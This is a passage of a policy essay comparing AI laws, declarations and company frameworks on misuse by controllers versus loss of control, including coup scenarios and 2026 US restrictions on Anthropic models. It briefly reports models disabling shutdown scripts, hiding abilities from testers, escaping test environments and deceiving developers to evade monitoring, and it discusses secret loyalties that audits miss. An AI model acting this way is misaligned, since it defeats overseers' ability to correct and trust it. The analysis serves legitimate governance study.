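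The Axios headline and summary describe people giving up power by choice, but Altman's and Wang's warnings about losing control could apply just as well to a takeover that nobody chose. Someone who favors a voluntary handover may be wrong, but isn't proposing to let a misaligned system seize power. Opposing any handover also doesn't prevent a person from building a system that escapes.

Rule by AI companies got the least attention in this debate, even though the participants run such companies. Somebody has to build a "god in a box" and decide who gets access to it. If a government gave a model from Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI authority over taxes or courts, the people who trained the model would have shaped its decisions, whether or not they had planned to. Altman and Wang want humans to stay in charge, but rule by their own companies would also count as humans staying in charge.

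Amodei's answer is better on this point because it specifies which humans should make the final decision. But it doesn't address the possibility that an elected parliament could follow every legitimate procedure in handing power to an AI, then find that it can't get the power back. His principle would also need to ensure that voters can reverse the decision later and that the company that made the AI can't stop them.

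Amodei's distinction between AI doing jobs and AI governing is sensible but may not hold for every job. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September. Writing code isn't governing, but if AI also designs its own successors and people can no longer check the work, the company could lose control of its systems without anyone deciding to give it up. Amodei seems to recognize this, since he also said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

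## Laws, declarations and company policies: whose misconduct they cover

Most AI safety rules guard against criminals, terrorists and AI systems that don't follow instructions. The rules that restrain governments come mainly from human rights law and largely exempt armies and national security. A president who sent AI-directed forces to detain parliament would therefore break very few AI rules, although he would commit a crime under much older laws.

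Laws, declarations and company policies can be compared on four points: whose misconduct they cover, whether that includes misconduct by the developer or a government, what they require someone to do about it, and who can enforce that requirement.

The main official texts differ in kind as well as content. The Bletchley Declaration is a statement that 28 countries and the European Union made at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and developers can choose to follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the act. California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act cover companies that build the most advanced models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. China's current guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written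 by TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is an expert review of the evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

| Text | Feared wrongdoer | Developer or government included? | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Unnamed misusers, and AI that escapes control | Neither is named as a wrongdoer | Cooperation and research | Nobody |
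| EU AI Act, banned practices | Anyone who uses AI in the listed ways | Both, but not for military or national security purposes | Stopping the practice | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | People who use AI for weapons, hacking or manipulation, and AI nobody can shut down | Developers in part | Assessing and reducing the risks | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Weapon makers, unsupervised models and models that evade control | Developers in part, but not lawful federal activity | Publishing and following a safety framework, and reporting incidents | California's attorney general |
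| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Similar duties, with faster reporting | New York's attorney general and financial regulator |
| Council of Europe treaty | Public authorities and companies | Both, but not national defense | Protecting rights and democratic institutions | The member states themselves |
| China's framework | Attackers, misbehaving models, secretive vendors and foreign states | Developers, and governments that restrict exports | Following guidance | Nobody directly |
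| International AI Safety Report | Malicious users and malfunctioning systems | Not as a separate category | Nothing | Nobody |

### The Bletchley formula

The Bletchley Declaration attributes the substantial risks of frontier AI to "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". These are the familiar categories of misuse and misalignment, but the declaration doesn't specify who might misuse AI or whose intent it should align with. This vagueness probably made it easier for both the United States and China to sign, since each could assume that "misuse" referred to the conduct of others.

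The AI Act's preamble uses nearly the same words to help explain what counts as a systemic risk. The findings that open California's SB 53 use a similar pair, warning of "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers systemic risks as well as malicious use and malfunctions, but the systemic risks it discusses are to jobs and human autonomy. The previous year's edition also included the concentration of the AI market, partly because many users could suffer at once if a dominant system failed, which is a different worry from tyranny. In both editions, a planned coup would have to go under malicious use, alongside scams and biological weapons.

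### How California defines a catastrophe

SB 53 does count a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but only if the consequences are bad enough. The developer's model must be foreseeably likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. During that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

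- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The last item treats control by the developer or user as safe. The list doesn't cover a developer or user who has full control and abuses it, except to make a weapon of mass destruction. The wording on oversight also excludes attacks that a human supervises. The definition would cover a company's AI system crippling a power grid by itself, but apparently not if the chief executive had watched and approved every step.

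There is a sensible reason for this. Prosecutors can charge a person who supervises a murder, so legislators may have wanted to cover cases in which there is nobody to charge. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to prepare for disasters, and only for those it defines. It therefore doesn't require a company to assess whether its own executives could use a model to seize power.

In the robot coup example, the incident would fit the definition if the machines acted on a goal of their own and killed 60 people. If a hacker had altered the model's weights and someone got hurt, the company would have to report a "critical safety incident". If the president ordered and supervised the attack, it would probably fit neither category. A takeover that hurt nobody and did little damage would fall below the threshold even if the machines had planned it themselves, because the definition covers deaths,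 injuries and property damage but not the loss of self-government.

The phrase "developer or user" is also unclear when the two disagree. Suppose the company that built the machines tells them to stand down while the president, who is using them, tells them to carry on. Whichever one the model obeyed, it would arguably be evading the other's control.

Two exceptions in SB 53 favor the president. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A coup isn't lawful, but the president's lawyers would presumably argue that this one was, and the courts might take months to rule otherwise. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the two could agree to terms that override parts of it.

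### Misconduct inside the company

SB 53 offers some protection against people inside AI companies. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes "by internal or external parties". Such protections could stop an engineer from planting a secret loyalty in a model, but perhaps not a chief executive with the power to authorize the change.

Large developers must also let certain employees report dangers anonymously. The company must normally share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it doesn't have to show a report to an officer accused in it. This exception is the clearest evidence in SB 53 that legislators thought a company's own leaders might be responsible for misconduct.

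However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a breach of the law or a serious danger resulting from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. If a chief executive told an engineer to make a model loyal to the executive, the engineer might meet neither condition and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

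A secretly loyal model might itself qualify as a critical safety incident, a category that includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a chief executive who planted the loyalty would be the person best placed to discover it and would have a strong reason not to report it.

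A company can also avoid public scrutiny of its best model by using it only in-house. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a new model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. For models used only in-house, a large developer must send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

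Before SB 53 passed, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could be interpreted to cover more than a public or commercial release in most of the texts, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. California's legislators chose a narrower meaning and dealt with internal use separately. Whether a law covers internal use matters for controller misuse, because Davidson and colleagues think exclusive access to the best AI might be enough to seize power.

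Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply to developers whose group has annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine would always be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. But the attorney general is elected and answers to neither the company nor the president, which would be valuable if either were responsible for the misconduct.

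New York's law imposes stronger duties than California's but concerns much the same dangers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared the two while both were still bills and noted that each would apply only to large developers of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

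### Safety law and human rights law

European law deals with the two risks through different instruments. The Code of Practice is the main safety text, and it requires developers to assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description also doesn't specify which humans, though in practice they would usually be the developer's staff or its customers.

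Manipulation is the risk most likely to cover misconduct by a controller. It includes using AI to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, which a ruling party or an AI company could do as easily as a foreign agent. Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, so a company could add the seizure of power to its list, but the Code leaves that largely to the company's judgment.

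At least one company uses only the standard four risks as the primary categories of its framework, which is hosted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The framework covers models the company uses as well as those it puts on the market, so it should apply to a powerful system kept in-house. But an assessment that looks only for those four risks could miss an executive who plans to seize power.

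The AI Act's bans are much closer to human rights law. They often target misconduct by whoever controls the AI, which may be working exactly as its owner intends. The act prohibits social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behavior or personality and then treats them badly for unrelated or disproportionate reasons. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding missing people, and normally requires advance approval from a court or an independent authority.

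Companies can be fined up to 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, but each member state decides whether regulators can fine its own public bodies, and how heavily. The act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It might therefore not cover a government that used AI to identify opponents for its intelligence service, although a government that used AI to score its citizens and allocate housing would be breaking the law.

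The Council of Europe's treaty comes closest to describing the president's coup. Its parties must take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. The treaty applies directly to public authorities but gives states more choice in how they deal with companies.

The treaty also leaves out the robots, because national defense falls outside its scope and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities are still supposed to respect international law and democratic institutions, so a president could not honestly claim that the exception permits a coup. But no international court enforces the treaty. Each state sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of the parties, so a president who had detained parliament would be responsible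 for the country's report.

Broadly, human rights law covers misuse by those who control an AI system, while AI safety rules cover misuse by outsiders and loss of control. SB 53's whistleblower clause and the Code's item on manipulation are partial exceptions. The division matters partly because the two kinds of law mostly work differently. Safety rules make developers test a model before they release it. The rights-based rules discussed here mainly prohibit certain uses, and someone usually has to notice a violation before anyone can stop it. None of these laws expressly requires developers to test whether a model would help detain a parliament, although developers could test for that in much the same way as they test whether it would help build a bomb.

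### China's framework

China's framework describes AI misbehavior in detail, including models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers, and exploited configuration flaws to break out of test environments into real outside systems. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack on its own, which is close to what Claude models did in Anthropic's tests.

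The framework also treats developers as possible wrongdoers. It criticizes closed models because the vendor alone designs their safety mechanisms, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. This is a fair complaint about the companies that control these models, but it suits China, whose laboratories make the best open-weight models while American companies keep their leading models closed. TC260 does warn about open models too, noting that users can strip their safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

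In the framework's discussion of supply chains, TC260 accuses certain foreign countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. China's own government appears as a supervisor. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates and censors the internet.

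The framework also lists the output of "illegal information" among the harms attackers can cause by bypassing a model's safeguards. The state decides what is illegal, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A safeguard that counts as a safety measure could therefore stop a model from helping a peaceful dissident as well as a terrorist.

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* had similar limits. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes it as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the private sector and not to the government.

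*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 showed increasing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. China Daily quoted a Shanghai researcher, Wang Yingchun, who called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Wang wrote that the framework protected national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. In Chinese official language, "social stability" often means an absence of organized opposition. Version 3.0 repeats the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times, but a government could meet that aim while using AI to suppress organized opposition.

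### "Human control" in London, Washington and Beijing

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, gave the fullest recent answer on which humans should control AI. In his November 30 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Specifying elected governments is much better than saying only "humans", because it rules out both unaccountable companies and unelected dictators.

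The statement has less to offer against an elected leader who misuses AI. Burnham wants international agreement on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks.
- Independent experts check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The middle two apply to developers, and the last would normally suggest criminals or hostile states. Governments would need a further guardrail, such as independent experts who check how ministers use AI.

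The first guardrail begins "AI does what we want". Like Wiener's "the purpose which we really desire", this assumes that "we" all want the same thing. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham was more precise, saying that there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently "acts as its developers intend" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). That is a serious technical problem, but solving it would give developers more control, and the public would still need some way to control the developers.

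Keir Starmer, who spoke for Britain on AI policy before Burnham, had raised this more directly in June. In *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that without guardrails, wealth and power might end up "concentrated in fewer hands". The November statement focuses on AI that builds its own successors and has no comparable warning.

The American and Chinese accounts of the Trump-Xi talks on November 19 give different versions of what the two leaders wanted to control. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports no reply from Trump. Xi had taken this position before. When he visited the White House in September and Trump resisted curbs on AI, The Business Times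 used the same phrase in the headline of *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The American account is narrower. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and he later said humans should be involved in launching a "major military operation". Requiring human involvement only in "major" decisions is a far weaker standard than requiring it in "any" decision, because a general could approve a campaign and let machines choose the targets.

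Even the stronger version requires only that a human be involved. According to Amodei, a person made the final decision in the Minab school strike. A president who ordered machines to surround parliament would also meet that requirement.

| Speaker | What he wants | Which humans? | Would the president's coup break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | Human control, with elected governments shaping AI's future | Elected governments that serve the public | Arguably, because he would no longer be serving the public |
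| Xi | AI that always remains under human control | Not specified | No |
| Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions | Not specified | No |

The United States and China can agree on human control partly because both fear AI that nobody controls, and neither has to accept limits on the people who control it. Each also sees AI in the other's hands as dangerous. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, while TC260's list of risks includes foreign export controls. Days before the talks, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

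The summits also did not settle what the technology is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed in September to call it "super intelligence". In November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump had talked with Xi about superintelligence without specifically defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) noted that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. "Guardrails" may therefore not mean rules that bind American companies.

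A shared fear of runaway weapons is still useful. If both armies really kept people in charge of launching attacks, neither would have to hand that decision to machines just to keep up with the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described that pressure as a structural danger. But the agreement would protect Chinese and American citizens more from the other country's machines than from their own governments.

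Burnham will face the same difficulty if he tries to turn his principle into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers do not face competitive national elections. Those rulers could easily endorse human control, but they would find it much harder to endorse "elected governments serving the public". If negotiators keep the slogan and drop that phrase, the compact will no longer specify which humans should be in charge.

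### What AI companies promise

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies deal mainly with what a model can do, and much less with who is using it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which added harmful manipulation and the risk that models might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. Like SB 53, the framework treats control by the operators as the safe condition.

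These frameworks restrain companies, which commit to assess dangerous abilities and put safeguards in place. But they are designed for a company that might be careless, and a chief executive who wanted power could satisfy every threshold on biological weapons. Such thresholds are also the same for an army as for any other customer. Limits on government customers are more likely to appear in contracts and usage policies, such as Anthropic's red lines on military use. The company's main way to enforce those limits is to stop supplying the customer.

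Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, which makes the developer's voluntary commitments legally binding. But the developer writes the framework and can change it without the state's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and behavior the company wants its models to have. One of the outcomes Anthropic most wants to avoid is a global takeover, either by AI systems or by people who use AI to seize power illegitimately. Unusually, the constitution expressly includes Anthropic and its employees among the people who might do this. Claude is supposed to refuse to help with such a plan even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning resembles that of Davidson and colleagues, who worry about AI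 replacing people who could refuse orders to help seize power.

The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, including Anthropic's ability to correct or retrain it. Claude can refuse an order it considers seriously wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to get its way. This is a sensible guard against both dangers, because refusing makes the model less useful to a tyrant and accepting correction makes it less dangerous if its own judgment is bad.

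A model that accepts correction also gives its controller a way around its refusal. A chief executive who could order retraining without anyone else's agreement could replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't. The constitution addresses part of this problem by giving the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, so an employee who secretly retrains the model has no claim on its obedience. But a model cannot easily tell whether an official process has gone wrong, and it may no longer object after retraining.

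Anthropic's constitution might not cover the models that government customers use. It applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says it has some specialized models that don't fully fit it. A military customer might therefore receive a model with different instructions about whom to obey. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but not to let those assessors examine the versions they sell to the military.

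## Which framing leads to better rules

Lawmakers will probably write better rules if they name the two dangers separately and specify the wrongdoer in each. Many measures that reduce one danger increase the other, which is easy to miss when considering only one. But this prediction is a judgment about how rules work, and very little evidence connects how people present AI risk to the laws that follow.

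### What a better framing would do

*Framing* means presenting an issue so that one cause, culprit or remedy stands out. One framing is better than another if it leads to rules that:

- cover every likely wrongdoer, including outsiders, company leaders, governments and AI systems themselves
- someone can enforce, even against a powerful wrongdoer
- don't make the other danger worse
- keep public support, even after an election changes who runs the government

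These aims can conflict. For example, a rule against misuse by a president covers an important wrongdoer, but the president commands many of the people who would have to enforce it.

### Three ways to present the danger

People can accept an argument that leads with human power without believing that a machine could have goals of its own. History has many examples of people abusing power, and courts, elections and competition law already exist to restrain them. Every AI system also has a developer, so rules that restrain developers may prevent some runaway AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would suit the human-power framing because it directly regulates the companies that control AI. The public may be receptive too, since more respondents to Quinnipiac's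 poll chose humans than AI agents as the greater concern.

The weakness of focusing on misuse is that a well-run company can obey the law and still train a system whose goals it doesn't understand. Lawmakers who think only about bad people have little reason to make that company test for unintended goals. They may also decide to counter concentrated power by giving everybody the most capable models, which could be disastrous if the models are dangerous.

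People who emphasize the risk of losing control of AI can reply that humanity may not get a second chance against a system that can defeat anyone who tries to stop it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, because laws, monitoring and rivals can constrain a person who misuses AI. Precautions against takeover therefore have to come early. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control, so political parties and even hostile countries can agree to prevent it.

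This framing makes control look like the solution, no matter who has it. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. A company could pass all these tests while its chief executive planned a coup. Amodei has written elsewhere about seizures of power, so the omission shows how easily people overlook that risk when they discuss what to test.

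Anyone who names both dangers has to explain what a proposed rule does about each. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to hope that people can take in a second danger without forgetting the first. But a message about both is longer, and politicians may repeat only the half that suits them. Ngo's single concept of a "misaligned coalition" would be simpler and cover both human misuse and AI acting on its own, though a law would still have to specify whom it restrains.

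| Framing | Covers every wrongdoer? | Can someone enforce the rules? | Avoids worsening the other danger? | Keeps public support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human power | Not AI itself | Often, through existing courts, but less easily against a government | Not if the remedy is to give everyone dangerous models | Probably, though each party suspects different people |
| AI beyond control | Not controllers | Against companies, as far as tests work | Not if the remedy is to give one controller more power | Probably, though many people worry more about jobs |
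| Both, separately | Yes | As well as the separate rules allow | More likely, because supporters must consider it | Uncertain |

### Six measures compared

The table gives the likely effect of each measure on the two dangers.

| Measure | Misuse by controllers | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Can restrain companies, but gives the government early access | Reduces it if the tests can find unintended goals |
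| Licensing | Restrains companies more, but lets the government favor its friends | Reduces it if the regulator refuses unsafe systems |
| Central control of computing power | Restrains most companies, but strengthens whoever is in charge | Reduces it by making large systems easier to stop |
| Open release of model weights | Reduces the advantage of a few controllers | Probably increases it, because nobody can recall a faulty model |
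| Training AI to obey | Increases it | Reduces it if the training works |
| Training AI to refuse unlawful orders | Reduces it unless the controller can retrain the AI | May increase it if the AI judges badly |

Government testing produces information about a model and gives officials early access that they could exploit. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an American plan for the government to preview advanced models before any other "trusted partner". Officials could spend that time looking for hidden dangers, but they could also use a new hacking tool before anyone else had a defense against it. Because this testing starts when a company wants to release a model, it can miss one that the company keeps for itself.

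Licensing also gives regulators the power to refuse permission. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. "Inevitably" is too strong, because published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would make favoritism harder to hide and easier to challenge. Licenses also favor companies that can afford the lawyers needed to get them, which could leave fewer companies in control of advanced AI.

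Central control of computing power has a similar effect on a larger scale. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, observe that concentration makes computing power governable and control over it worth acquiring. An authority that can shut down a runaway system can also shut down the opposition's systems. Moreover, the amount of computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* recommends it only as a first screen, because developers can use methods that need little computing to change what a trained model can do.

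Open release works in nearly the opposite way. It stops a few companies or governments from keeping a model to themselves, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that it helps independent researchers study safety. But it also lets terrorists remove the safeguards. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Restricting publication may be difficult in the United States. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that court rulings have left the federal government little room to do so. Open release also does little to stop a company from publishing last year's model and keeping its best one private.

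The conflict is clearest in the choice between training AI to obey and training it to refuse. An obedient robot army would stand down when ordered, but it would also surround parliament if told to. An army trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse to surround parliament, but it would have to judge which orders were lawful, and people would need a way to correct it when it was wrong.

One partial solution is to let a machine refuse some orders to act, such as an order to detain legislators, but never resist being switched off. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes roughly this approach. This approach works less well if the machines are guarding parliament, because switching them off could be the first step in a coup. Requiring a court to approve the shutdown would help, but it would also make malfunctioning guards slower to stop.

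### Why well-aligned AI may be easier to misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this conflict in the methods developers use. They argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible, without any alignment.

The most common methods involve learning from feedback. In the best-known version, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces the human judges with a language model. Developers usually want the resulting system to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to criminals as well as doctors, and only harmlessness counts against misuse. Training for harmlessness can also be shallow. Users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove its effects.

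*Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity. Researchers identify patterns associated with traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them. The same method can make a model less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users can't apply it unless someone has published or stolen the weights.

Access therefore determines who can misuse these methods. Anyone with a chatbot can try to get around its safeguards, and a customer with permission to train it further can change its behavior. Its developers can do much more, and a government can force them to do it. Whoever can retrain a system that serves everyone may make it serve them instead. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its methods make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

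*Corrigibility*, meaning that people can correct a system after building it, has the same drawback. Safety researchers want it because developers will make mistakes, but anyone who can correct a system can also repurpose it.

A critic could answer that the real problem is too little alignment, because a properly aligned AI would refuse to help a tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept part of this. If developers aligned a system with everyone whose interests matter, it would ignore none of those interests. They also expect that a superhuman system that tried to resist misuse would usually succeed. But they doubt that developers will manage all of this. Training might make a system controllable without making its refusals reliable, which would give wrongdoers a useful tool with weak protections. Customers may also prefer an assistant that does as they ask.

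The critic's answer works better against misuse by users than against misuse by the people who control the AI. A company can improve its AI's refusals until few customers get around them, but only if it wants the AI to refuse.

None of this is a good reason to abandon alignment. Companies will make AI follow instructions anyway, since customers won't pay for a system that ignores them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say alignment may be worthwhile even if it always increases misuse, depending on how much it changes each risk. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and discuss only a few methods, so their paper is more useful for understanding how the tradeoff could arise than for estimating its size.

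They also suggest research that might protect against takeover without giving controllers a better tool:

- *Robustness* research aims to keep a system's behavior stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It could make safeguards harder to get around without giving anyone a new way to steer the system. However, a robust system with bad goals would also be harder to redirect.
- *AI control* research looks for ways to keep a system safe even if it is trying to get around its overseers.
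- Training systems to have goals with clear limits, instead of open-ended ones, could give them less reason to seek power.

AI control is the least neutral of these, because a chief executive could use the same monitoring to catch an AI that was about to report his misconduct.

### Measures that help with both dangers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about social measures than technical ones. They think that slowing the race between developers, clarifying who is liable for harm and requiring outside risk assessments could each reduce one danger without increasing the other. This depends heavily on who runs the measure. A risk assessment by an independent body restrains a company without giving anyone much more power, but the same assessment by a president's own officials may give the president more power.

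Outside audits are the most promising example. An auditor searching for hidden goals may find one that emerged by accident or one that an executive planted. Kwon and colleagues reported that audits can miss secret loyalties if they examine only inputs and outputs, so auditors need to see how the company trained the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want routine safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers as well as its users.

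Companies could also disclose what they train their models to do, including whose instructions a model should follow, which orders it should refuse, and how its training balances the company's interests against everyone else's. Auditors could then compare the model's behavior with the disclosure, and a mismatch would be a warning sign whether it came from an accident or a plot. Disclosure alone wouldn't stop plotters, because they would lie about what they had trained the model to do.

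Wider access to oversight means letting more people check powerful AI without giving them the model itself, which keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. Opposition legislators, judges and independent researchers could see test results, and employees could report misconduct to a body that neither the company nor the president controls. Some findings would still have to stay secret for a time, because every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

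Someone also has to be able to punish the violations that auditors find. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei for comparing independent monitoring of Anthropic to banking regulation. Karpf argues that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

### The American government and two Anthropic models

In 2026 the US government restricted access to powerful AI models, mainly because it feared hackers might misuse them. The measures gave the government a great deal of new power, with few visible limits on its use.

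In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government review advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the review could take up to 30 days and would focus on hacking and other threats to national security. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, which Just Security argued Trump could not lawfully have imposed without authority from Congress.

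Supporters of AI regulation disagreed about the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought its structure was workable but that it should have been mandatory. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a victory for the administration's safety-minded officials, but objected that the public and the laboratories' employees had a right to know how the review would work.

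Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

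David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the lack of a formal testing process or agreed threshold. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so outsiders could not tell whether the government's motive was safety or revenge.

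The models returned on July 1. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, concluded that the ban had hurt the people who defend computer systems. The ban may also have affected Anthropic's competitors. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for the administration's approval before launching it broadly. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework had become voluntary in name only.

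The administration reportedly finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) why the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to see the framework. On October 30, officials responded by withholding all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that they did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

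Conner says secret rules could allow a president to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, giving it early access to the best models, and deny the Democrats the same access. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to find out.

Some of the government's actions may have been justified. Conner concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and officials have a good reason not to publish exactly which hacking skills alarm them. But they could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal, because none of that would help hackers.

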